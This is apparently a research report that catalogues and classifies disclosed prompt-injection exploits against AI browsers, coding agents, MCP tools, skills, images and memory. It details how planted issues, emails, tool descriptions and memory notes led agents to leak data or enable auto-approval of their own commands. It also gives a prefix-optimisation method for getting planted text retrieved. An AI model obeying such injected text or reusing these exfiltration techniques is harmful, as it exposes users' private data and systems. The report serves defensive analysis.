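When Anthropic announced its Chrome extension in August 2025, it warned that attackers could hide instructions in websites, emails or documents (quoted in Willison, 2025). Four groups of researchers have since published attacks on the extension, and only one of the four attacks hid instructions in this way.

In March 2026, the security firm Koi published ShadowPrompt, an exploit of Claude's browser extension. The extension accepted prompts from any subdomain of Claude's website. One subdomain hosted another company's CAPTCHA software, including an old version with a flaw that let any website run code there. A victim only had to visit a malicious page, which could invisibly load the old version and use it to send Claude a prompt. Claude treated the prompt as the user's own. Koi reported the flaw on December 26, 2025, and on January 15 Anthropic restricted the extension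 to prompts from the main site.

That restriction didn't stop other extensions from running scripts on the main site. In ClaudeBleed, published in May 2026, LayerX used a second extension to send Claude arbitrary prompts. When Claude asked for approval, the extension kept sending "yes" until Claude went ahead. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic replied that it was already fixing the same bug. Anthropic released a fix on May 6 that LayerX called partial.

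After the fix, outside software could start only nine fixed tasks, with prompts that Anthropic had written. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security showed that another extension could still start them by simulating a mouse click, because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click came from a person. Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. By default the user has to approve the task before it runs, and Manifold scored the severity of this case at 7.7. It raised the score to 9.6 for the "Act without asking" mode, in which the task runs immediately.

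The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the July version of the extension and confirmed the flaw. Manifold had reported it to Anthropic on May 21. Anthropic closed that report because an earlier one, covering the same underlying problem, "remains open pending a complete fix". Manifold found the relevant code unchanged on July 7, and Anthropic hadn't responded publicly by July 14.

The attack that opens Constantin's July round-up has no injection surface under the definitions used here, so it is not counted. The attacker supplies a click that selects one of Anthropic's instructions, but no instruction of their own. Manifold nevertheless classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection.

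The fourth attack did use planted text. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, published in August 2026, describes an email with hidden text, fake conversation turns and instructions in an image. When the user asks for a summary of recent mail, Claude runs a script that appears to generate an identification number. The script loads a package from the attacker's server, and the package copies the inbox, shares the user's Google Drive files with the attacker and intercepts login codes for other accounts. Anthropic closed the first report as "informative" and ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure programme.

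Zenity adds that a web page, comment or shared document could have started the same attack. That is plausible, but the demonstration used an email, so the case counts as an email exploit rather than a multi-surface one.

| Disclosure | Product | What the attacker supplied | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits audit | Comet | A page that the user summarises | Web page |
| Brave's attack | Comet | A comment on Reddit | Web page |
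| Zenity's file theft | Comet | A calendar invitation | Calendar |
| Zenity's two Atlas attacks | ChatGPT Atlas | A comment on X | Web page |
| ShadowPrompt | Claude for Chrome | Page code that sends a prompt | Web page; best alternative: other |
| ClaudeBleed | Claude for Chrome | An extension that sends a prompt | Other |
| Manifold's attack | Claude for Chrome | A simulated click | None |
| Zenity's account takeover | Claude for Chrome | An email | Email |

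ShadowPrompt is the hardest exploit to classify because the attacker's page holds the prompt, but Claude receives it through the extension's messaging system and never reads the page. Defences that inspect page text would miss it.

As with IdentityMesh, knowing the target isn't enough to tell where the instructions were placed. None of the eight rows is among Brodt and colleagues' 36 cases. Adding them to the main count would skew it towards web pages, just as searching for attacks on office software skews results towards workplace content.

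### Links that carry the instruction

An attacker can also put the instruction in a link to a page that someone else controls. The page can belong to a bank or a newspaper and contain nothing malicious.

In HashJack, which Cato Networks (2025) published on November 25, the attacker adds an instruction after a # sign at the end of a genuine web address and gets the victim to click the link. The text after the #, called the fragment, normally tells the browser which part of the page to show, but some AI browsers also passed it to their assistants as part of the full address. The page loads as usual, and nothing happens until the victim asks the assistant a question. The model then reads the instruction along with the page.

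HashJack worked on Comet, Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome. Cato's six scenarios include false medical information and callback phishing, which leads the victim to phone a scammer. Comet could also send data out, because it could take actions as well as answer questions. The browser never sends the fragment over the network, so website owners and company network monitors can't see the instruction, as Infosecurity Magazine's *HashJack Indirect Prompt Injection Weaponizes Websites* explains. Microsoft and Perplexity fixed the flaw, but Gemini was still at risk at publication, according to Hackread's *HashJack Attack Uses URL ‘#’ to Control AI Browser Behavior*.

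The Reprompt attack put its prompt for Microsoft Copilot in a link's parameter, a part of the web address that passes information to a website. The security firm Varonis, which published the attack in January 2026, found that Copilot's protection against leaks covered only the first request, so the prompt told Copilot to do everything twice. Further instructions came from Varonis's server, so nobody could tell from the link alone what data the attacker wanted.

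LayerX had reported a similar attack on Comet, called CometJacking, in August 2025. One URL parameter held the prompt, and another made Comet consult its memory and connected accounts instead of searching the web. The prompt told Comet to encode the user's emails or appointments before sending them to the attacker, and the encoding was enough to get past Perplexity's checks for sensitive data. Perplexity saw no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable".

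The two kinds of link need different defences. In HashJack, the instruction reaches the model as information about a page, so a browser can remove the URL fragment or treat it as untrusted. In Reprompt and CometJacking, the instruction arrives as the user's request, so a defence that treats only outside content as untrusted won't apply. The product would have to show the prompt and wait for the user to submit it.

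### The problem of being read

In many of the web exploits above, the researchers opened the planted page themselves or gave the system its address, so the tests provide little evidence of how a model would come to read the page in a real attack. If the instructions are in a link, the model doesn't have to find a page because the victim's click delivers the text, but the attacker still has to get the victim to click. A comment on a popular thread can reach the thread's existing readers. An attacker who has only an unknown website needs it to be found through search.

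The software that prepares a web page for the model may remove the instruction. An HTML comment, for example, reaches the model only if the software passes on the page's code and not just its visible text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a survey of injections on the public web, includes this difference among its research questions.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how often a search system would find planted text. They argue that earlier researchers mostly assumed it would be found, for example by putting the injection in the "latest email" and having the user ask for that email. They used 11 standard collections for testing search systems, each containing between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they took 100 ordinary queries and planted one malicious text per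 query. They counted an attempt as successful if the text ranked among the top five results.

Plain injections never matched a query better than the genuine documents in any of the 11 collections, because they were about overriding the model's answer, while the queries were about finance, medicine or other subjects. Copying the query into the planted text helped only somewhat. It worked about 20% of the time in a collection of debate arguments.

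The researchers then wrote a program to find a short prefix, ten tokens by default, that would raise the text's rank. Like the office search systems in the previous section, these systems compare vectors for the query and the document. An attacker who can't see the collection doesn't know what score the text has to beat, so the program simply makes the similarity as high as it can:

1. It draws 5,000 random prefixes, with every token equally likely at every position.
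2. It adds each prefix to the malicious text and measures the similarity to the query.
3. It keeps the best 20% and makes their tokens more likely in the next draw.
4. It repeats this for 30 rounds and returns the best prefix.

The third step updates the probability of token v at each position:

p_new(v) = (1 − α) p_old(v) + α p_best(v)

Here p_best(v) is the token's share of that position among the best prefixes, and α, set to 0.55, controls how fast the probabilities change. For example, if a token has a probability of 1% and appears at that position in 10% of the best prefixes, its new probability is 0.45 × 1% + 0.55 × 10%, or about 6%.

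With prefixes of five to ten tokens, the planted text reached the top five almost every time in seven of the collections. In two harder collections, it needed prefixes of about 15 tokens to get there more than 80% of the time. Collection size made no visible difference, but the quality of the competing documents did. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of 0.75 to the query when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. An attacker would therefore do better targeting an obscure question than one that many good pages answer.

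The program needs up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model. Those calls cost $0.21 per question with OpenAI's model, or about $21 for 100 questions. However, the attacker has to guess the questions and know or guess which embedding model is in use. Prefixes made with one small open model succeeded only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, although prefixes made with OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 74% across the models tested.

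These results apply more directly to a company's document store than to the open web. The test systems ranked documents only by vector similarity, while a web search engine can also use a site's reputation and the links to it. An attacker with a new website would have to overcome those signals too.

Even when a planted text is retrieved, the model may not follow its instruction. Chang, Bao and colleagues report high success at both steps. In one test, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and a single planted email made a group of agents running on GPT-4o send out login keys in over 80% of trials. In *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 planted texts reached the top five results, but in 416 judgements of answers produced without defences, the researchers confirmed no case of a model following the instruction and left 16 unresolved.

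The two models in *SearchInject* were small and answered only 38% to 52% of ordinary questions correctly. Some planted instructions asked for text in a simple cipher, and several attacks that seemed to succeed had actually failed because the model hadn't applied the cipher. A more capable model might have carried out the task, or recognised the injection and ignored it.

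## Repositories, tool descriptions and skills

An attacker's instructions are more likely to reach a model from an issue in a public code repository than from an unknown website. Developers use coding agents to work through issues, whereas a search engine would first have to find the website.

Reports often use one label, such as "MCP attack", for three different places where attackers put instructions. Repository content consists of a project's source files, issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments. Tool descriptions come from MCP servers, and skills are packages that users install.

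The surfaces differ most in who can write to them. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) separates attackers who can only post content, such as issues and pull requests, from those who can also publish MCP servers, skills or extensions. Publishing a server or a skill isn't difficult, but someone then has to connect the server or install the skill.

| Content | Who can write it | What brings it to the model |
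|---|---|---|
| Issue in a public repository | Anyone with an account | A request about the issues |
| Pull request description | Anyone who can propose a change | A request about the pull request |
| Source file | The owner, or an outsider whose change the owner accepts | Work on the code |
| Tool description | Whoever controls the MCP server | Connecting the server |
| Skill | The author of the package | Installing and using the skill |

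An outsider can also publish a repository and wait for a developer to download it. The repository may include a rules file, which tells a coding agent how to behave in that project. According to Maloyan and Namiot, agents treat these files as trusted configuration. They cite a test of 314 attack texts in which success ranged from 41% for attacks meant to leave something lasting behind to 84% for attacks meant to steal data. A rules file works much like a skill, but it counts as repository content because it arrives with the code instead of being installed separately. Both categories fall under developer content.

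### From a public issue to a private repository

GitHub's MCP server gives an agent access to repositories on the user's GitHub account. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with several private repositories and one public one, where anyone can open an issue. The attacker opens an issue there containing an instruction for the agent.

The attacker's instruction takes effect only when the owner asks an agent to look at the open issues. The agent fetches the issues through the MCP server and reads the instruction. It then collects data from the private repositories and puts it in a pull request in the public one, where anyone, including the attacker, can read it.

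Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack with Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop. The public repository held a simple Pac-Man game. The agent's pull request contained information about the user's private projects, plan to move to South America and salary.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking individual actions. A user who did check might notice the agent opening a private repository, but that could also look like a normal part of fixing a bug.

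Maloyan and Namiot describe the exploit differently. In their version, the issue asks for a list of the user's SSH files, which can include login keys, and the user never sees a confirmation request. Both versions start from an issue, so the surface code is the same, but theirs would mislead readers about what the attack requires.

The server worked as its developers intended, so Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching it. Invariant Labs recommends a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, and it had a product for enforcing such rules. The rule would have stopped this attack when the agent moved from the public repository to a private one, but it would also stop legitimate work across two repositories.

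In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. GitHub warned in the announcement that public issues, comments and README files can contain instructions that trick agents into leaking credentials. The scan would probably not have stopped the Pac-Man attack, which leaked a salary rather than a credential.

The well-known GitHub MCP exploit isn't among the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues collected. Adding it would raise the number of single-surface cases for repository content from five to six, compared with eight for web pages.

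### Pull requests and source files

#### CamoLeak

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code on GitHub. The attacker put the instruction in a pull request description, using GitHub's official feature for hidden comments. The usual notification to the repository's owner didn't show the hidden text. When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot followed the instruction with that user's permissions, which could include access to private repositories.

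GitHub's pages load images only from domains that GitHub owns. GitHub serves images from elsewhere through its own image service, Camo, using signed addresses that an attacker can't forge. The researcher therefore had GitHub sign one address for each letter and symbol in advance and put them all in the hidden comment. Copilot then displayed invisible images in the order that spelled out the stolen text. ZombieAgent later used a similar set of prepared addresses against ChatGPT.

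In one test, the attack extracted the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project. In another, Copilot searched the victim's code for a cloud access key and leaked what it found. By August 14, 2025, GitHub had fixed the flaw by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. This stopped the attack from sending data out, but Legit Security mentions no change to how Copilot reads hidden comments.

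Brodt and colleagues date CamoLeak to June 2025, when the researcher found it. Legit Security's account mentions the August fix, so a count by publication date would place it in the third quarter of 2025 at the earliest.

Pull requests can also affect agents outside GitHub's website. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* warns that a malicious issue or public pull request could make Copilot's agent mode perform sensitive actions without the user noticing. GitHub found several such exploits in its assessment and has addressed them.

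#### A coding agent that changed its own settings

The flaw CVE-2025-53773 let an attacker run commands on a developer's computer through GitHub Copilot. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Copilot could create and edit project files without asking the user, and it saved each change immediately. One of those files held the project's settings, including an experimental option to approve all of Copilot's actions automatically.

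Johann Rehberger's injected instruction made Copilot turn this option on. Copilot then ran a command without asking, and the instruction could specify a different command for each operating system. In the first demonstration, the command opened the calculator, and in a later one it downloaded malware that connected the computer to a remote server. Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025, and Microsoft, which was already tracking it, released a fix in August. At least one other researcher had reported it independently.

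Rehberger's post lists a source file, a web page, an issue and a tool response as places the instruction could go. Rehberger used a source file in the demonstration "because it's easiest to test with", so the demonstration is weak evidence about which surface an attacker would choose.

The choice also affects the main count, where the case is coded as a multi-surface exploit. A report must show which surfaces work, and the original post does so only for repository content. Recoding the case would reduce web pages and links from 12 to 11. Workplace content would stay at 12 and become the largest category, and developer content would stay at nine.

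#### IdentityMesh

An agent logged in to several systems can carry data between them, even if they have no direct connection. *IdentityMesh* (Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, 2025) describes three attacks that exploit this.

In the first exploit, a stranger fills in a company's contact form, which creates a support ticket. When an employee asks an assistant to process new tickets, it collects information from Notion and Slack and publishes it in a GitHub issue. In the second, a bug report leads a company's custom support agent to post a malicious link in a Slack channel. The third targets Perplexity's Comet browser through a GitHub issue with fake troubleshooting steps. Comet opens the user's Gmail, copies the latest email and posts it as a comment on the issue.

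For IdentityMesh, Brodt and colleagues record only the GitHub issue. Two of the three attacks in the original report start from tickets, but the report doesn't identify the assistant or agent in either as a named product. Only the attack on Comet qualifies as a disclosed exploit, so IdentityMesh is coded as repository content rather than as multi-surface.

#### AgentHopper

AgentHopper shows how one infected repository could lead to others. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes a test virus that combined flaws in GitHub Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. Its single instruction had a different branch for each agent:

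1. A coding agent reads the instruction and uses the matching flaw to download and run a program.
2. The program looks for other code repositories on the developer's computer.
3. It inserts the instruction into their files and uploads the changes to GitHub.
4. Another developer downloads the infected code, and that developer's agent reads the instruction.

Rehberger built in a safety switch that required approval before infecting each repository. The vendors had fixed all four flaws by the time the post appeared. The post recommends protecting signing keys with a passphrase and restricting who can change a project's main branch, which could stop the third step even if another agent has a similar flaw.

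The stricter version of the main count excludes AgentHopper because Brodt and colleagues list its target only as AI coding assistants, without naming a product. The original post names four products, so AgentHopper belongs in the stricter version too. Including it raises that version's total for developer content from seven to eight.

### Agents that start without a request

In most of these attacks, the instruction takes effect only when a developer asks the agent to do something. Some projects, however, run agents in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes software. If the agent starts whenever someone opens an issue or pull request, an attacker can deliver the instruction and start the agent by opening one.

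Schneider's *AI agents as attack pivots* describes Clinejection, an attack that a researcher disclosed in February 2026. The title of a single GitHub issue could compromise the entire build pipeline of an AI coding assistant. An attacker who controls a pipeline that publishes software may be able to reach everyone who installs the next version.

Agents that review pull requests automatically have the same weakness. A pull request also gives the attacker more places to put text, because the agent may need to read the title, description, comments and changed files. All of these are repository content, so the count doesn't need a separate surface for pull request agents. A column showing whether the agent started automatically would be more useful, since asking users to be careful doesn't help when no user is involved.

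An agent can also do damage while appearing to do its job. In a 2025 case cited by Brodt and colleagues, instructions in a GitHub issue made Copilot insert a backdoor into a project, and the change could pass human code review. Requiring human approval of an agent's work is useful, then, but not sufficient.

Some attacks through a repository are not prompt injection. Datadog Security Labs found that when a developer marked a downloaded project as trusted in OpenAI's Codex or Claude Code, the project's configuration could run code before the developer had written a prompt and without any response from the model. These are serious flaws in coding agents, but a count of injections should exclude them because no model followed the attacker's text.

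### How a tool description steers an agent

As soon as an agent connects to an MCP server, its software adds the server's tool descriptions to the model's input, where they stay throughout the conversation. A malicious server can therefore influence the agent before the user types anything, even if the agent never calls the server's tools.

Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack that uses a tool description to steal a user's chat. The server appears to offer a spelling and compliance checker. The tool's description instructs the model to send the tool the whole conversation once a phrase such as "thank you" appears. The attacker then receives every message up to that point.

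Waiting for a phrase makes the attack harder to notice than sending data with every tool call. An attacker could also choose a more selective trigger, such as a number in the format of a bank account or a cloud access key. Trail of Bits argues that stealing conversations can be more useful than running commands on the victim's computer, because running commands is more likely to attract attention. The agent may also be running in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it.

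Getting someone to install the server is the hard part. An attacker could publish it in a registry or slip a change into an existing open-source project, but both can take time. Trail of Bits cites the XZ Utils backdoor, which someone inserted into a widely used program in stages over almost two years. If one researcher notices the malicious description, the attacker has to start again.

This is the only case in the main count where the instructions appeared solely in a tool description. Brodt and colleagues list its target as "MCP-based agents", not a named product, so the stricter version of the count has no such case.

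#### One attack with two surfaces

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published two weeks before the Trail of Bits post, names the product used, the coding editor Cursor. Cursor was connected to a legitimate MCP server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server offered a tool that returned a random fact, and the tool's description was harmless when the user approved it.

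The second time the malicious server started, it supplied a different description for its random-facts tool, with instructions about the WhatsApp tool. When the user next sent a message, the agent changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added the user's chat history. The agent never had to call the random-facts tool, so isolating the malicious server's code would not have prevented the attack.

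Cursor asked the user to approve the message, but the window showed a short greeting, and the user had to scroll right to see the stolen text. MCP clients also didn't notify users when a tool description changed, and Trail of Bits recommends that they do.

Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment that needed no malicious server. The attacker only sent the user a WhatsApp message, which the agent read when it listed recent chats. The attack extracted the phone numbers of the user's contacts.

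The researchers found the second attack slightly harder. The original instruction didn't work, so they made it look like part of the data the WhatsApp tool returned. They suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions because of their training, or that the results are less prominent in the model's input. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers give no success rates. Ye and colleagues found that models judge a text's role largely by its style, which also suggests that training provides only limited protection.

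The case gets one row, as ReLeak does, because one report demonstrates both attacks. It counts as a multi-surface exploit spanning tool descriptions and chat.

### Hostile data from an honest tool

MCP tools often fetch text written by people who have no control over the server. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes an attack through the legitimate MCP server of Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Sentry's customers put a public key in their website's code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Anyone can copy the key and submit a fake report.

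The attacker's report contains a command in a section that looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetches the report and runs the command with the developer's permissions. The attacker may then be able to steal passwords and access keys for other systems.

Tenet Security disclosed the attack in June 2026 and reported an 85% success rate in controlled tests against coding agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data did not prevent the attack. Tenet's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on the injected errors.

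Tenet also found 2,388 exposed organisations. They weren't necessarily victims, since an attack also requires someone at the organisation to ask an agent about the fake error.

Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter that blocks one specific attack text. An attacker can probably get past it by rewording the text.

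Agentjacking is best coded as "other", because no specific surface code fits it well. An error report isn't stored with the source code, and the attacker didn't write a tool description or a skill. "Form" is the best alternative, because strangers can submit both error reports and form entries, but it would put text written for developers under workplace content.

Two 2025 attacks on Cursor also put instructions in data written by outsiders, so they could work even if the tools that fetched the data were trustworthy. In CurXecute, an instruction in a Slack or GitHub message let the attacker run code on the victim's machine. In AgentFlayer, an instruction in a Jira ticket led to stolen credentials.

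#### What the label "MCP attack" does to a count

| Attack | Who wrote the instruction | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of conversation history | The operator of the MCP server | Tool description |
| WhatsApp | The operator of an MCP server, or anyone with the victim's number | Multi-surface: tool description and chat |
| GitHub MCP | Anyone with a GitHub account | Repository content |
| CurXecute | The sender of a Slack or GitHub message | Multi-surface: chat and repository content |
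| AgentFlayer | The author of a Jira ticket | Ticket |
| Agentjacking | Anyone with the public Sentry key | Other |

Only two of the six attacks placed an instruction in a tool description, and one of those also worked without it. Classifying all six under tool descriptions because they involve agents with connected tools would raise the count from two to six.

Making the same mistake in the main count would move CurXecute and AgentFlayer to tool descriptions, raising that surface from one case to three. Workplace content would fall from 12 to 10, and developer content would rise from nine to 10.

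A company can defend against malicious tool descriptions by reviewing servers before connecting them and checking for later changes. The same review would find nothing wrong with Sentry's server, because the attacker's text arrives later, in the data.

A malicious MCP server doesn't necessarily involve prompt injection. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a package found in actual use that had fifteen clean versions before its author added a line of code to send data out. That code leaked the data without a model having to follow an instruction.

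### Skills and trusted instructions

Filtering every instruction out of a skill would make the skill useless. Suppose a skill for preparing expense claims tells the agent to read receipts and send the totals to the accounts department. A malicious version also tells the agent to send copies of the receipts to an outside address. Both instructions involve reading receipts and sending something, and both come from a file the user chose to install. To recognise the second as an attack, the agent or a reviewer has to know which address is legitimate.

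Defences that limit the influence of untrusted sources won't restrict an instruction in a skill if the system's policy classifies skills as trusted. Chang and colleagues recommend limiting even trusted content to what the user's task requires.

The skill with invisible Unicode characters shows why reading a skill before installing it may not be enough. The user can't see commands written in these characters, but a model can still process them.

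Invisible instructions were less reliable than visible ones when Rehberger tried them in a source file for the GitHub Copilot attack, though they succeeded several times. Models often refused to follow them, and VS Code typically displayed a warning about the invisible characters. A program that checks skills could search for such characters, but that search would miss a malicious instruction in ordinary text.

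The Claude Cowork exploit from January 2026 used a skill in a Word file, and Brodt and colleagues record the result as stolen files. It is the only exploit in their collection that used a skill, and the invisible-character case would be a second. Two cases are too few to show whether skills are easier to exploit than other developer content.

Publishers and marketplaces could check skills before users install them. Maloyan and Namiot compared four platforms and found that GitHub Copilot's extensions went through a marketplace review, while those for Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI Codex had none. Without a review, users have to judge whether a skill's author is trustworthy, and few are likely to read every file in a package.

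### The number of coding agents

Coding agents make up 28 (53%) of the 53 agentic projects that OWASP tracks in 2026. Brodt and colleagues classify seven of their 21 cases from 2025 and January 2026 as attacks on coding assistants. The count rises to 10 (48%) if it includes AgentHopper and the two attacks on Devin, which they put in other categories.

So coding tools don't appear in these exploits more often than their share of OWASP's projects would suggest. This supports the view that developer content became more common in exploits because more products started to read it. The comparison is rough, since OWASP counts a small project the same as one with millions of users. Help Net Security also cites an analysis by investment firm a16z in which coding is by far the largest use of AI in companies, so counting projects may understate how common coding agents are.

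Seven of the 10 cases involved developer content, one involved a web page and one involved a Jira ticket. The surface of the tenth is unspecified. The growth in coding agents has therefore probably produced some web and workplace cases too.

Two recent flaws show why OWASP's counts of security advisories can't be used as counts of injections. A flaw in Cursor let an attacker tamper with the agent's environment so that approved commands ran malicious code. A flaw in OpenAI's Codex let the agent's own output change the limits of its sandbox. An injection might be one way to exploit either flaw, but neither description specifies where the injected instructions would be placed.

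Rapid development could also increase the number of advisories, because frequent changes create more opportunities for ordinary bugs. Seven projects in OWASP's survey release updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. A project that publishes its flaws promptly will also have more advisories than one that fixes them quietly. Anyone using these advisories to count injections would have to check each one to see whether a model had to read and follow the attacker's text.

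## Images and memory

Many reports of prompt injection mention an image or an assistant's memory, but few of the attacks started there. An image usually reaches the model inside an email, a web page or an upload, and memory usually holds an instruction that the assistant first read somewhere else. The main count therefore has one image case and no memory cases. Someone who classified the cases by the wording of the reports could count eight image cases or six memory cases.

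### Instructions in the pixels

The only image case in the collection by Brodt and colleagues is the October 2023 attack on GPT-4V. In the best-known version, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside uploaded what looked like a blank white square. It contained off-white text with an instruction to mention a sale at a cosmetics chain instead of describing the text, and the model complied. No data leaked and the model used no tools, but a person looking at the picture would have had no reason to suspect that it contained an instruction.

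Attackers can also hide text by exploiting image resizing. Many assistants shrink a large picture before passing it to the model. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each small block and discards the rest. Shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width and height this way keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker who changes only those pixels, about 6% of the total, controls the entire image the model receives. The full-size picture can still look ordinary while the small copy contains readable text.

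In August 2025, Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack on several Google products using images whose instructions become visible only after resizing. One of the products, the command-line assistant Gemini CLI, sent out the user's calendar data. This would be a second image case, though it isn't in Brodt and colleagues' collection. Showing users the resized image would help, since they can't see the instructions in the original.

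Attackers may also turn to images when a vendor has defended other routes better. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how Johann Rehberger tried in May 2024 to plant false memories in ChatGPT through an uploaded image, a connected Google document and a web page. The image worked first. The web page failed until Rehberger found two tricks, which worked only some of the time. He suspected that OpenAI had quietly added protection to browsing but not to images or connected documents. All three surfaces eventually worked, so the report counts as a multi-surface exploit.

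Zenity's attack on Claude for Chrome also put some of its instructions in an image, but the image arrived in an email, so this report classifies the attack's surface as email.

### Images that carry data out

Images often appear in reports because they carried the stolen data, not the instructions. Willison's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes an early example by Roman Samoilenko. A website added instructions to any text that a visitor copied from it. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, the instructions made the chatbot display a one-pixel image whose address contained data from the chat.

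At least seven of the 32 indirect cases in the main count used images as an exit:

- the June 2023 attack on Bing Chat
- SpAIware, against ChatGPT
- EchoLeak
- CamoLeak
- ForcedLeak
- GeminiJack
- Notion AI.

Classifying these seven cases under images would raise the image count from one to eight and lower the web page count from eight to six. Images would then be the most common surface in the collection, even though only one of the eight attacks had its instruction in a picture.

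Attackers can also change how they get data out while keeping the rest of the attack much the same. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how Rehberger looked for a way to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through its preview of web code. The preview removed ordinary image tags, but Rehberger found that it would load a background image from a style sheet, and later that it would load a font from an outside server. The font worked in more places because Microsoft restricted fonts less.

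### Entry and storage in memory attacks

In ChatGPT, the model saves a note to memory by calling a tool, and the software adds the saved notes to the model's input in later conversations.

#### SpAIware

The SpAIware exploit placed its instructions on an untrusted website. When the user had ChatGPT open the site, the instructions made it save a note in its long-term memory telling it to send the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, ChatGPT continued to send them in every new conversation, through an invisible image.

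OpenAI handled the two steps of the attack separately. Rehberger reported in April 2023 that images could be used to send data out, and in December OpenAI added a check on outside addresses, but only to the web application. The macOS app, released later, lacked the check. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that outsiders could plant memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. The full attack followed in June, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September.

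That fix stopped data from being sent out, but a website or document could still make ChatGPT save a false memory. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* shows that a false memory can do harm even if no data leaves, because one planted by a website could stop ChatGPT from working across sessions until the user deleted it.

#### ZombAI

ZombAI used memory to give the attacker continuing control. The planted note contained instructions for ChatGPT to fetch new instructions from GitHub whenever the user started a conversation or typed a greeting. ChatGPT cached pages it had visited, so Rehberger made it store a counter in memory and open the next numbered GitHub issue each time. Through these issues, he changed the user's stored name and made ChatGPT generate an image. The last step was to leak data to a Microsoft storage service whose access logs Rehberger could read.

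Brodt and colleagues list the entry point as a "Browsed webpage", and the main count follows them. But in the demonstration that Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes, the page was itself a GitHub issue. IdentityMesh also began with a GitHub issue opened in a browser, and it counts as repository content. Treating ZombAI the same way would have these effects:

| Result | Main count | With ZombAI as repository content |
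|---|---|---|
| Web pages, single surface | 8 | 7 |
| Repository content, single surface | 5 | 6 |
| Web pages and links | 12 | 11 |
| Developer content | 9 | 10 |
| Developer content before 2025 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| p-value for the change over time | 0.013 | 0.11 |

Developer content would still grow, but from one case to nine instead of from zero. One disputed code is also enough to make the change statistically insignificant, which is another reason not to rely on that test.

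#### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Entry and storage are most clearly separate in the Copilot case, because the user acts between them. The user uploads the document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. Copilot gives a normal summary and asks whether it was helpful. Answering either "yes" or "no" makes Copilot save the attacker's note. From then on, when the user pastes a password or code into any conversation, Copilot opens a preview that loads a font from the attacker's server, with the password or code in the font's address.

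Microsoft reported the memory flaw fixed on December 6, 2025, and finished blocking the data exfiltration route on March 5, 2026. The consumer version of Copilot, a separate product, also saved false memories from an uploaded file. Rehberger criticises Microsoft for turning memory on by default in companies without recording memory changes in the audit log, which leaves investigators with little evidence.

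Rehberger had already planted lasting memories in Google's Gemini. OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that the attack bypassed restrictions on sensitive tools that applied while Gemini processed untrusted data. Microsoft (2026) attributes the power of such attacks to the delay. It now scans content for injections before saving it and checks whether an explicit memory write fits the user's task. The second check is relevant to the Einstein case because a user who says a summary was helpful hasn't asked for a rule about passwords.

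A rule saved to memory remains after the document it came from is deleted, and the assistant can later treat it as trusted guidance. Chang and colleagues therefore argue that defenders need to control what the assistant saves to memory and how it reuses what it saved, as well as controlling untrusted sources.

### Cases where memory might be the entry point

#### ElizaOS

ElizaOS, the framework for cryptocurrency agents, is the best candidate for a true memory surface. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write an agent's context at time t as

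c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)

where p_t is the user's prompt, d_t is outside data, k is fixed knowledge and h_t is the stored history. In a direct memory injection, the attacker changes h_t itself, which requires write access to the database or log files. In an indirect one, the attacker puts the instruction in an earlier prompt or piece of data, and the agent stores it.

In the main example, an indirect attack, the attacker sends the agent a Discord message containing malicious instructions and, on the last line, an ordinary question. The agent answers only the question but stores the whole message. Another user later asks the agent on X to transfer cryptocurrency. Because the two platforms share one memory, the agent retrieves the attacker's message and sends the money to the attacker's address.

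The surface is chat. Although the attacker typed the message to the agent, as in direct prompt injection, the attack counts as indirect under the test applied to Reprompt because the person harmed was a different user.

Malicious instructions were harder to block once the agent had stored them. In a simpler attack, a reply on X caused the agent to send a small amount of real cryptocurrency. Patlan and colleagues stopped that attack by wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model to distrust it. The same kind of defence failed against instructions already in the agent's memory.

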